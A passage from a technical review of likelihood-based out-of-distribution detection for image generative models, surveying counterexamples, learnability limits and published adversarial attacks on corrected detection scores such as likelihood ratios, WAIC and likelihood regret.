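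That is correct, but the density can still be extremely small. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 grey level, and a picture of a house number differs from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph, typically by 20 levels per value. Each image has 3,072 values, so the picture's log-density would be roughly 600,000 nats below that of a normal image. To reverse the ranking, a change of coordinates would have to alter volumes by a factor of about e²⁰⁰ per value, far more than any ordinary image format does. Le Lan and Dinh's argument is therefore strong for anomalies that resemble normal data, but weak for pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

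### A counterexample made of balls and shells

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which an attacker can fool a model on about half of all inputs even though the model nearly matches the true distribution. The paper's models learn a separate density for each class and assign an input to the class that makes it most likely. A detector rejects inputs whose likelihood is low under all classes.

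The data are d-dimensional and come from two equally common classes. They lie in three regions: a ball of radius 1, a thin shell of thickness Δ around it, and a far shell between radii 2 and 3. The data are uniform within each region, and the table gives the probability of each region under each class.

| | Ball | Thin shell | Far shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0, data | λ₁ | 1 − λ₁ | 0 |
| Class 0, model | (1 + Δ)⁻ᵈ | 1 − (1 + Δ)⁻ᵈ | 0 |
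| Class 1, data and model | λ₂ | 0 | 1 − λ₂ |

The model is exact for class 1. Its only error is to treat class 0 as uniform over the ball and thin shell together. Enlarging the ball's radius by a fraction Δ multiplies its volume by (1 + Δ)ᵈ. For Δ = 0.01 and d = 3,072, that factor is about 2 × 10¹³, so the model assigns the ball only about one part in 2 × 10¹³ of class 0's probability.

Suppose λ₁ is one in ten thousand and λ₂ is one in a hundred million. The KL divergence between data and model is then about 0.001 nats in one direction and 0.00005 in the other. By comparison, a difference of 0.01 bits per dimension between two models of CIFAR-10 is 21 nats per image. The error would also be hard to detect in training, because a sample of 50,000 inputs would contain two or three points of class 0 in the ball and almost certainly none of class 1.

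Almost half of all inputs belong to class 0 and lie in the thin shell, where the model classifies them correctly. An attacker can move any of them straight towards the centre, by at most Δ, until it enters the ball. Inputs there belong to class 0 with 99.99% probability, so the correct label is still class 0. But the model places far more of class 1's probability in the ball than of class 0's, and it classifies the moved input as class 1, at odds of about 190,000 to 1.

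The move also raises the likelihood. In the thin shell, only class 0 contributes to the model's density. In the ball, class 0 contributes the same density and class 1 adds to it, so the total is about 190,000 times higher, a gain of 12 nats. A detector that rejects low likelihoods therefore accepts the moved input if it accepted the original.

If the radius of 1 stands for the length of a typical image whose values have a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, Δ = 0.01 is a tiny perturbation, typically about 0.6 levels per value. High dimension makes this possible. In 100 dimensions, the same enlargement multiplies the volume by only 2.7, and the model would put 37% of class 0 in the ball. λ₂ would then have to be far above 0.37 and far below λ₁, which is impossible because λ₁ can't exceed 1. Fetaya and colleagues state formally that for any chosen closeness, confidence and Δ, the attack is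 possible on more than a third of inputs if the dimension is high enough.

In the counterexample, the moved input still belongs to class 0 and lies where normal class 0 inputs occur, so the detector is arguably right to accept it and the classifier makes the mistake. The example is therefore not an into-distribution attack, but its geometry also applies to OOD inputs. A region with a negligible share of the volume can lie within a short distance of nearly every point in a much larger one. As in the earlier needle example, a model can wrongly give such a region a high density with almost no increase in its training loss, and an attacker may be able to reach the region from most nearby OOD inputs.

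A detector that also rejected unusually high likelihoods would stop this attack. Only 0.005% of normal inputs lie in the ball, so rejecting everything in it would cause almost no false alarms. But this defense depends on the attacker being unable to aim for an ordinary score, as in this construction. Attackers can sometimes do so, as in the attack on Glow that matched the scores of real faces.

### Attacks on flows that also classify

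Fetaya and colleagues also tested real models, using versions of Glow with a separate Gaussian for the codes of each class. With ordinary training, the basic version reached only 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 3.47 bits per dimension. Accuracy was low because a label among ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, while the image takes more than 10,000, so a model loses little likelihood by ignoring the label. Two modified versions, one that gives classification more weight in training and one that also reserves part of the code for the class, reached 83.2% and 84.0%, at 3.54 and 3.53 bits per dimension.

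The CIFAR-10 detector rejected images above 4.0 bits per dimension, and the MNIST detector rejected those above 1.4. These thresholds accepted all MNIST test images but only 78.6% of CIFAR-10 test images, so the CIFAR-10 detector was strict, with a false-alarm rate of 21.4%.

The attacks perturbed normal images to make the classifier choose the wrong class without setting off the detector. The perturbation's ℓ2 norm was limited to 1.5 for MNIST and 33/255 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values spanning a range of 1. These limits allow a typical change of about 12 grey levels per pixel value for MNIST, but only 0.6 for CIFAR-10.

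Fetaya and colleagues adapted two attacks to the detector. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to look for a small perturbation that changes the predicted class, and they added a penalty for exceeding the detector's threshold. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients, starts from an image that the classifier already puts in the wrong class and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. In the adapted version, rejection by the detector counts as an extra class called "non-image", and the attack starts from a real photograph of the target class. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded without detection. Paired figures are for the two modified models.

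| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, aimed at the classifier only | 0%, 1% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, adapted to the detector | 17%, 14% | 6%, 3% |
| Boundary, aimed at the classifier only | 43%, 36% | 67%, 72% |
| Boundary, adapted to the detector | 0% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack fooled both the classifier and the detector every time with the same budget as the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the low Carlini–Wagner figures reflect a weakness in that attack. Testing with only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have made the detector look strong. The 0% for MNIST needs similar caution, because the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded in some MNIST cases and the unadapted boundary attack succeeded in many.

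To explain the difference between the datasets, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes and scored the blends. For MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two real images, and every blend passed the detector in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. For CIFAR-10, every blend passed in all 1,179 pairs, and the blends scored slightly higher on average than the real photographs. An attack that has to move an image from one class to another without being rejected therefore faces a barrier on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

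The CIFAR-10 result is another case of likelihood inversion. An equal blend of a cat photo and a truck photo is not a CIFAR-10 image, but averaging two unrelated photos halves the pixel variance, and lower contrast tends to raise the likelihood.

Fetaya and colleagues then pasted MNIST digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of these images correctly, but blends between them behaved like blends of CIFAR-10 images, so difficulty in classifying the images was not the cause. They attribute the behavior to the large amount of variation in the images that is unrelated to their class. They report no attacks on this dataset, so the link between the blends and the attacks remains a plausible hypothesis.

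These attacks all start from normal images, so they show that likelihood is a poor safeguard for a classifier, but they don't show that OOD inputs can get past a detector. The models are also far from perfect, so we can't infer from their failure what a much better model would do.

### No detector works for every kind of unfamiliar input

A more accurate density can make detection worse. In an example by Li and colleagues, normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 has an AUROC of 0.855. As the model's mean moves towards minus infinity, the AUROC rises to 0.921, the best possible, although the model's error on the normal data grows without bound. The correct model does worse because it also assigns low likelihood to very low values, which doesn't help when the OOD data are on the high side.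 But if the OOD data had a mean of −2, the correct model's AUROC would still be 0.855, while the wrong model's would fall towards 0.079.

Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real data. They fitted Gaussians to the features that an ImageNet classifier extracts from images, and OOD detection improved steadily as they made the fit worse by simplifying the covariance. Among RealNVP models of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with better likelihoods weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10.

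The best detector therefore depends on where the OOD data lie. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about those data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains why this holds for detectors that use a single score. Suppose two images have the same score and each makes up 1% of the normal data. If an OOD source produces one of them 2% of the time, never produces the other, and otherwise matches the normal source, its scores have exactly the same distribution as the normal scores. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate then flags 5% of the OOD inputs, which is no better than chance. This example is rather harmless, because every input from the OOD source could have been a normal one.

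*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that OOD detection may not be learnable even if normal and OOD inputs never coincide. Learnable here means that an algorithm trained only on normal data can approach the lowest possible error for every pair of distributions in a given collection. Even without overlap, no algorithm can do this if the detectors come from a family of limited capacity, such as networks of a fixed size. For a single normal class and a finite number of possible inputs, learning is possible only if the family can divide the inputs in practically every way. The number of possible 8-bit images of CIFAR-10's size is finite, but it is 256³⁰⁷², and no usable network family can divide that many images in practically every way.

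Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, remove the limit on capacity and find that learning can still be impossible. For example, two million codes might be split evenly into normal and OOD with no pattern. After 1,000 normal examples, nearly all the normal codes remain unseen, and a detector cannot tell them from the OOD ones. A detector that accepts only codes it has seen rejects at least 99.9% of normal inputs, while one that accepts everything misses every OOD input. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if half of the test inputs are OOD, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below 25% for every pair of non-overlapping normal and OOD distributions.

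Collecting more data after deployment doesn't solve the problem unless someone labels it. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that adjust themselves to unlabelled inputs. Suppose 5% of incoming inputs are OOD and their scores are distributed exactly like those of the most unusual 5% of normal inputs. About 9.75% of all inputs then have scores in that range. Harmless drift in the normal data could produce the same scores. To keep its false-alarm rate at 5% even if drift is the cause, the detector can reject only about half of the inputs in that range, so it catches at most 51% of the OOD ones. The paper notes that the outliers in its benchmarks are much easier to tell from normal inputs than those in this worst case.

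### Data with known structure

Real data are not arbitrary, and Garov and Chaudhuri show that modest assumptions can make detection learnable. One assumption is that every OOD input lies farther than a known distance τ from all normal ones. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. Another assumption is that normal and OOD inputs don't overlap and the normal density doesn't change too abruptly. The detector can then estimate the density and accept inputs where it is high enough. This supports likelihood-based detection in principle, provided that the density estimate is accurate. Likelihood inversion shows that trained models' estimates often aren't.

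The distance assumption also gives some protection against attack. A perturbation of size ε leaves an OOD input more than τ − ε from every normal one, so a detector that accepts only inputs within τ − ε of a training example rejects every such attack. To avoid false alarms on perturbed normal inputs as well, the detector must accept everything within ε of a normal input, which is possible if τ is at least 2ε. For an ℓ∞ limit of 8 grey levels, each OOD image must differ from every normal image by more than 16 levels in at least one value. Photographs of animals almost always differ from photographs of house numbers by that much, so in principle a detector exists that can separate the two under both kinds of attack.

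Learning it from a realistic number of examples is harder. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions leaves only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of its volume, so small balls around the training images may cover very few new normal images. The problem is much less severe if normal data vary in only a few directions, as they might for a fixed camera that photographs the same part under the same light. With 30 directions, increasing the radius of a 30-dimensional ball by 1% multiplies its volume by only 1.35, too little for the ball-and-shell construction to work. An attacker can still change an image in other directions, but an accurate model would give the changed image a low density.

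Such a setting can still lack the necessary gap. If a hairline crack changes no pixel value by more than 16 levels, an image halfway between the sound part and the cracked one is within 8 levels of both. Whether a detector accepts or rejects that image, one of the two attacks succeeds.

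## Do corrected scores hold up against attack?

Most attempts to repair likelihood-based detection keep the generative model and change the score. They mainly aim to undo likelihood inversion, so that a model trained on CIFAR-10 rejects images of house numbers. Fixing inversion does not ensure robustness to attack, because an attacker who knows the corrected score can optimise it as directly as plain likelihood. Researchers have attacked some of these scores, but for the others, the best evidence of robustness is how the score works.

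### Likelihood ratio with a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat an input as a mixture of background and meaningful content. In Fashion-MNIST, the background is mostly black pixels, and the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood under their PixelCNN++ model. To cancel this influence, they train a second model on copies of the training data in which random values replace some of the originals, usually 10% to 20% of them. The noise damages the content but leaves the general background statistics for the second model to learn. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

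$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels out. The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. For DNA sequences from bacteria discovered after those in the training data, it rose from 0.626 to 0.755. These results relied on other OOD datasets, which Ren and colleagues used to choose the amount of noise.

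The ratio comes with a guarantee that plain likelihood lacks. If OOD inputs really came from the background model, then

$$\Pr(\mathrm{LLR}(x) \ge t) \le e^{-t}$$

because the ratio p_θ/p_θ₀ averages at most 1 over samples from the background model. A threshold of 20 nats would let through at most two such inputs in a billion. But this is a statement about random draws, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random.

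The Gaussian example from earlier sections shows how little the correction may change. Suppose the background model is a Gaussian with a variance of 1.2 in each of the 3,072 dimensions, where normal data have a variance of 1. The ratio is then

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) \approx 280 - \frac{\|x\|^2}{12}$$

This score still depends only on the distance from the origin, so it ranks inputs the same way plain likelihood does. The outlier at a distance of 60 still passes after moving 2.93 units inwards. Against a real network, the attacker would run gradient ascent on the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Smoothing an image would help less than before because it tends to raise both terms, but the attacker could still search for changes that raise one more than the other. This account of real networks is inferred rather than taken from a measured attack.

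Simple changes to an image can move the likelihood ratio a long way. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, tested the ratio on a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, with CelebA faces as the OOD data. When they trained the background model on noisy images, the AUROC was 0.010 for faces at a fifth of their normal brightness, 0.333 for unaltered faces and 0.870 at 1.8 times normal brightness. When they trained it on blurred images, the AUROC instead fell as brightness rose, from 0.941 to 0.458 to 0.004, and making the faces 20% brighter was enough to cut it from 0.458 to 0.087. These changes are easy to see (20% is about 26 grey levels for a mid-grey pixel), but the picture is still clearly a face, and making them requires no gradients.

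### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues correct for image complexity, which they estimate with a lossless compressor such as PNG or the more modern FLIF. With D values in the image and L(x) as its compressed size in bits per value, the score is

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x)$$

A higher score means a more suspicious image. The score is another likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the background model, since a file of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ⁿ.

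Take the average Glow scores from the 2018 experiments, 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for SVHN. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 photograph compresses to 6 bits per value, or 2,304 bytes, and a house number to 4 bits per value, or 1,536 bytes. The corrected scores are

$$S_{\text{photo}} = 3.46 - 6 = -2.54, \qquad S_{\text{house}} = 2.39 - 4 = -1.61$$

The house number now scores as more anomalous than the photograph, because Glow encodes the photograph in about 7,800 fewer bits than the compressor does, but the house number in only about 4,900 fewer.

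Serrà and colleagues suggest several ways to set a threshold, including rejecting every image that scores above zero. Both images here score below zero, so that rule would accept the house number. A good generative model may need fewer bits than a weak compressor even on unfamiliar images, so it is safer to set the threshold using the scores of held-out normal images.

With FLIF, the correction raised Glow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950, and against plain colours from 0.024 to 1.000. It also raised AUROC against traffic signs (0.609 to 0.931) and CelebA faces (0.621 to 0.863). Performance can depend heavily on the compressor. For Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

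The correction can create a new failure on VAEs. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that the plain likelihood of a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 separated random noise from photographs perfectly. After the correction, the AUROC fell to 0.032 with PNG and 0.054 with JPEG2000. They explain that a VAE's likelihoods differ much less between datasets than those of Glow or PixelCNN, while noise compresses far worse than photographs. The compression term therefore outweighs the likelihood term, and the detector accepts noise. An attacker could probably exploit this without gradients, by adding noise to an image until it passes.

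Against a flow, an attacker has to lower the difference between the two terms. If the threshold in the example is −2, the difference for the house number must fall by 0.39 bits per value. The attacker could raise the likelihood while keeping the file size the same, or add 150 bytes to the file size while keeping the likelihood the same. Adding detail that the model predicts better than the compressor does would help. The same faint pattern in the red, green and blue channels might work, because PNG predicts each channel separately, while a flow can learn that the channels usually vary together.

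Arvinte and colleagues found that it was hard to achieve both high likelihood and high complexity in a diffusion model, but an image doesn't need both to pass this detector. In their near-sample attack, the log-likelihood rose by 1.16 per value while the PNG file shrank by only 0.15 bits per value. A score that subtracts one from the other would have improved by at least 1 bit per value, more than twice what the house number needs to pass. The attack started from a normal photograph and the model wasn't Glow, so this result indicates only how far such a score can move.

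Liang and colleagues attacked the compression-corrected score directly, using Glow trained on CelebA. They repeated their spiral attack with the same budget but matched the corrected scores of 160 faces. The AUROC was 0.500, which is complete success because the attack tries to equal normal scores, not exceed them. The altered images still looked like spirals.

This is the clearest measured failure of a corrected likelihood score, but the test used only one starting picture, and the paper doesn't report whether the detector rejected that picture before the attack. It also doesn't explain how the attack handled file size, which changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. An attack could ignore file size when computing the gradient and measure it again after every step.

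### Two-sided tests

If OOD images can have suspiciously high likelihoods, an obvious remedy is to reject both extremes. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, describe a version based on ranks. Given N training images, the score is

$$T(x) = \left|\,\#\{i : p_\theta(x_i) \le p_\theta(x)\} - \frac{N}{2}\,\right|$$

The corrected score measures how far an input's likelihood rank is from the middle of the training set. With 1,000 training images, an input that ranks 520th scores 20 and one that ranks 990th scores 490. The detector rejects inputs with high scores. For RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, this correction raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.07 to 0.86. The correction can't help when the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images already overlap, and against ImageNet the AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

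The typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 works on batches. It compares the average negative log-likelihood of M inputs with an estimate Ĥ of the entropy of normal data, and rejects the whole batch if

$$\left|-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(x_m) - \hat H\right| > \epsilon$$

The batch test performs poorly on small batches. For batches of two, Serrà and colleagues list AUROCs of 0.420 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.140 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. An attacker who controls a batch only needs to make its average likelihood match that of the training data. For example, an SVHN image at 2.39 bits per dimension and a noisier image at 4.53 average 3.46, the same as CIFAR-10.

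In the Gaussian example, a two-sided test with a 1% false-alarm rate accepts points between 53.6 and 57.25 units from the origin. It rejects the origin itself, which plain likelihood accepts. But half of its false alarms are points too close to the origin, so its outer limit is slightly looser than the one-sided limit of 57.07. The outlier at 60 therefore has to move only 2.75 units to be accepted, instead of 2.93 under the one-sided test.

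Song and colleagues showed that OOD samples can evade a two-sided likelihood test. They generated images from a RealNVP trained on SVHN, multiplying each random code by a "temperature" T before decoding. Higher temperatures give more varied images, which have lower likelihoods under a second RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10. The second model averaged 3.48 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, 1.51 on samples at T = 0.7, 2.88 at T = 1 and 5.43 at T = 1.3. At T = 1.10, the samples' likelihoods clustered around the CIFAR-10 median, and the two-sided test had a low AUROC. The same approach worked against a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST, using samples from a model trained on MNIST.

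The samples looked nothing like the training images, and the attackers had to tune only one number, T. The defender couldn't fix this by reversing the test, since it would then accept images with extreme likelihoods. This failure was measured on images from a generator rather than on small perturbations of an existing picture.

Small perturbations should also work on out-of-distribution images that get higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones, because it is easy for an attacker to lower their likelihoods. In Kim and Yoon's experiment, faint noise lowered the likelihoods of SVHN images from above those of CIFAR-10 images to below them. Some intermediate noise level must bring them close to the CIFAR-10 average, where a two-sided test would accept many of the images. This is an inference, because Kim and Yoon didn't test a two-sided detector.

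Song and colleagues proposed a different remedy that uses batch normalisation, a network layer that rescales internal values by their mean and variance. A trained model normally takes these statistics from its training data. When it takes them from the batch under test instead, the average bits per dimension barely changes for CIFAR-10 images (3.48 to 3.51), but rises from 2.44 to 11.10 for SVHN images and from 5.43 to 16.0 for samples generated at T = 1.3. The change in likelihood detected most OOD datasets with an AUROC near 1.

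This score depends on the other images in the batch. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against ImageNet fell from 0.98 when OOD images made up 90% of the batch to 0.74 when they made up 15%. An attacker who adds a single image to a batch of normal ones would leave the batch statistics almost unchanged. Song and colleagues did not optimise any samples against the batch-based score.

### Disagreement between models

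Choi and colleagues, whose 2018 attack on VAEs appeared earlier, proposed a score called WAIC, after the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion. It uses several models, typically five, which differ in their random starting parameters. The score is the mean of their log-likelihoods minus the variance:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

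The correction assumes that independently trained models assign similar likelihoods to familiar inputs but not to unfamiliar ones. At 3.46 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image has a log-likelihood of about −7,370 nats, and a house-number image at 2.39 has about −5,090. If the standard deviation between models is 10 nats for the first and 60 for the second, subtracting the variance gives scores of −7,470 and −8,690, which correctly ranks the house number lower.

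Choi and colleagues reported that WAIC with Glow reached an AUROC of 1.000 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, up from 0.075 for a single model. They found this surprising because in a Gaussian example WAIC is highest at the origin, just like likelihood. Other researchers couldn't get the same gain with other models. Song and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.16 with RealNVP and 0.09 with PixelCNN++. Ren and colleagues got 0.221 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST with five PixelCNN++ models.

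In the one attack that Choi and colleagues report, a single-step perturbation defeated the likelihood of their VAEs, but WAIC still had an AUROC of 1.000 on both datasets. However, they describe the perturbation as an attack on the likelihood, not on WAIC. It probably raised the likelihood under one model far more than under the others, which would increase the variance that WAIC penalises.

An adaptive attack would follow the gradient of WAIC itself. That requires gradients from all five models, about five times the computation, but poses no other obvious difficulty. Liang and colleagues attacked an ensemble of six adversarially trained classifiers in a similar way. They altered random noise until the outputs of all six networks matched those for normal CIFAR-10 images, and the ensemble's AUROC was 0.500. Their budget was large, an average change of about 46 grey levels per value, and classifiers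 aren't density models. The result still shows that an attacker can get the desired outputs from several networks at once.

### Likelihood regret

A VAE's encoder learns to choose good codes for the training data as a whole, and it may choose badly for an unusual input. Xiao, Yan and Amit measure how badly. They keep the decoder fixed, optimise the distribution over codes for the one input under test, and record how much the ELBO improves:

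$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*, \hat\tau(x)) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*, \phi^*)$$

Here θ* is the trained decoder, φ* the trained encoder and τ̂(x) the best mean and variance for the code of x. High regret suggests an OOD input. The AUROC rose from 0.193 to 0.875 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.201 to 0.988 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. CelebA and bedroom photographs remained difficult, at 0.714 and 0.691. The decoder has to stay fixed, because optimising it as well lets the VAE fit any image, familiar or not. The AUROC for SVHN was only 0.195 when both were optimised.

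An attacker needs an image for which the encoder's output is already near-optimal. The image doesn't have to be likely, because regret measures only how much optimisation improves the ELBO. The attacker doesn't have to differentiate through that optimisation. If it converges, the envelope theorem gives the gradient of the first term with the optimised parameters, τ̂, held constant. The attacker then needs one optimisation per step. Xiao, Yan and Amit report less than 0.3 seconds for a regret calculation, so 1,000 steps would take about five minutes.

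False alarms may be even easier to cause. A perturbation that makes the encoder choose a bad code for a normal image raises the regret, even if the image's true likelihood hardly changes. Neither attack has been measured, so we don't know how small the perturbations could be.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues replace the optimisation with an estimate of how much the model's parameters would change if the input joined the training set. Their score, ROSE, is

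$$\mathrm{ROSE:}\quad g^{\top} F^{-1} g, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

where F is the average of ggᵀ over normal data. They compute this separately for each layer, standardise the results and use the largest. On their CIFAR-10 VAE, ROSE had an AUROC of 0.907 against SVHN and processed about 110 images a second, compared with 2.5 for likelihood regret. It was also much less sensitive to brightness than the background-model ratio, with AUROCs between 0.774 and 0.976 for CelebA. Brightness changes are not adaptive attacks, though. An attacker would look for an image with a small gradient g, which again need not be a familiar one.

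### How well the gains carry over

The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair nearly all of these papers report results for. Even with no attacker, the performance of several corrections depends heavily on the model.

| Score | Plain likelihood | Corrected score | Results from other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-model ratio, Ren and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.930 (PixelCNN++) | 0.265 (VAE, Xiao, Yan and Amit); 0.479 (Glow, Choi, Yoon and colleagues) |
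| Compressed size, Serrà and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.950 (Glow) | 0.912 (VAE, Xiao, Yan and Amit); 0.882 (Glow, Choi, Yoon and colleagues) |
| Two-sided rank test, Song and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.86 (RealNVP) | 0.845 (Glow, similar test, Serrà and colleagues) |
| WAIC, Choi and colleagues | 0.075 | 1.000 (Glow) | 0.16 (RealNVP) and 0.09 (PixelCNN++), Song and colleagues |
| Likelihood regret, Xiao, Yan and Amit | 0.193 | 0.875 (VAE) | 0.953 (VAE, Choi, Yoon and colleagues) |

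A good result on this pair doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. When Choi, Yoon and colleagues applied the background-model ratio to Glow, its AUROC was 0.002 for MNIST digits and 0.001 for plain colours, so the detector ranked almost every one of those images as more normal than CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Matching the features of a normal image

Some detectors first run the input through an encoder, which reduces it to a short list of features, and compute a score from the features alone. Liang and colleagues attack the encoder by changing an OOD image until its features nearly match those of a chosen normal image, much as they matched likelihoods in their attack on Glow. If the features are identical, every score computed from them is identical too, so the attacker doesn't need to know which score the detector uses.

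A linear encoder shows why such matches exist. Let z = Wx, where W turns M input values into K features and K is much smaller than M. Any change δ with Wδ = 0 leaves the features exactly as they were. There are at least M − K independent directions of this kind, and an attacker can move as far along them as the valid range of pixel values allows. To match a chosen target, the attacker solves Wδ = z_normal − z_OOD. If the rows of W are independent, a solution always exists, and the shortest one satisfies

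$$\|\delta\| \le \frac{\|z_{\text{normal}} - z_{\text{OOD}}\|}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}$$

where σ_min is the smallest factor by which W can stretch a combination of its rows. If the features differ by 10 and σ_min is 5, a change of length 2 or less is enough. The attack is cheap when the encoder reacts strongly to small changes. Valid pixel ranges could rule out the exact solution, and a deep network is linear only over short distances, so in practice the attacker takes many small steps.

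Liang and colleagues also give a counting argument. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, turns an image of 150,528 values into 512 features. The image takes 1,204,224 bits to store and the features at most 16,384, so a vast number of possible images must have the same features. This doesn't prove that an image with normal features lies near a given OOD image, or that such an image is itself unfamiliar. Their stronger argument is that OOD images probably cover the whole feature space, but they assume that the encoder scatters those images there at random.

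The experiments are more convincing. A chest X-ray and a lung scan were each altered to match the ResNet-18 features of 1,000 ImageNet images, with an average error usually below 0.1% of the largest feature. The ℓ2 budget was 5, equivalent to changing each value by about 3 grey levels. The classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 0.643 for the X-ray and 0.633 for the scan, so even these close matches left some difference. When the starting image was noise and the budget was 20, or about 13 grey levels, the AUROC was 0.500.

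They also attacked other detectors on CIFAR-10, starting from noise and using the same large budget as against the ensemble. The AUROC was 0.500 for ODIN, which adjusts a classifier's confidence, for Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier on examples of outliers, and for a detector that compares correlations between features in every layer. For a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance between features, the AUROC was 0.500 when they matched its score directly. Matching its features instead gave 0.467, or 0.179 when the detector preprocessed its inputs. In that last case, the detector scored most attacked images as more normal than the real ones.

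A flow, by contrast, is invertible, so two different images never share a code. It discards information only at the end, when it reduces the code and the volume term to one likelihood. An attacker can still match that likelihood easily in principle, with thousands of pixel values to adjust and only one condition to meet. Liang and colleagues attacked both plain and compression-corrected Glow this way.

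A detector can discard information and still resist attack. The distance-based detector in the previous section reduces each image to one number, its distance from the nearest training example, yet it rejects every perturbed OOD image if the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images is large enough. An attack can succeed only if the detector accepts some input that the attacker can reach by perturbing an OOD image. Liang and colleagues failed to break one method, Certified Certain Uncertainty, which models the density of pixel values with mixtures of Gaussians.

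### Does InFlow detect attacks?

Kumar and colleagues say that InFlow, their extended flow, reliably detects outliers, "including adversarial attacks". Its attention mechanism is a switch, c(x), that equals 1 for inputs it judges normal and 0 for all others. The switch multiplies the scale and shift in every coupling layer:

$$b' = b\,e^{\,c(x)\,s(a)} + c(x)\,t(a)$$

When c(x) = 1, the network is an ordinary flow. When c(x) = 0, every layer leaves its input unchanged, and the likelihood is the Gaussian density of the raw pixel values. Kumar and colleagues argue that this density is lower than the likelihood of normal images, so c(x) largely determines the result.

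InFlow sets the switch with a statistical test of whether the test images and a set of normal images appear to come from the same distribution. The test compares short feature vectors that an encoder produces from the images. It needs at least two test images, so it is better suited to recognising a group from a different source than to judging a single input. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, InFlow reached an AUROC of 1 against SVHN, CelebA and four other datasets, but only 0.556 against Tiny ImageNet. Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower score to overlapping classes and to the detail lost when they shrank the images.

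InFlow's attack experiments perturb in-distribution images, so they test whether it detects altered normal images. They don't show that InFlow rejects an OOD image that someone has altered to pass as in-distribution, which is the harder problem.

An attack on InFlow would have to target the switch, c(x). Because c(x) is either 0 or 1, its gradient is zero almost everywhere and would give an attack on the final likelihood no useful signal. The attacker could instead perturb an image so that its encoder features match those of normal images, as Liang and colleagues did with classifiers. With the switch at 1, InFlow acts as an ordinary flow and has the same likelihood inversion. Whether such an attack would succeed with a small perturbation is an open question.

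### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The attacks by Song, Liang and their colleagues predate newer methods that change what the detector measures. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, compute likelihood on learned features instead of pixels. This can avoid the influence of smooth backgrounds, but it also exposes the detector to the encoder's weaknesses. If an attacker matches an OOD image's features to those of an in-distribution image, the two have the same likelihood, however accurate the density model is.

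Kim and Yoon add noise to each input before scoring it, with more noise for inputs that are less like normal data. Their noise experiment suggests this should help on natural images. An attacker would do best to target the similarity measure, because an OOD image that appears similar to normal data receives little noise and keeps its misleadingly high likelihood.

Goodness-of-fit tests on latent codes, another approach from 2026, use more of the information in a flow. A code of 3,072 values that are all 1 or −1 has a squared length of exactly 3,072, so it has the same density as a typical Gaussian code, and a two-sided test on that density would accept it. A test that compares the distribution of the values with a bell curve would reject it. But if the test ignores the order of the values, it gives the same result for every rearrangement of a normal code, and the flow can decode those rearrangements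 into very different images. An attacker must meet more conditions than with a single likelihood, but still far fewer than the number of pixel values they can adjust.

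## What can be proved about perturbed familiar inputs and their reconstructions?

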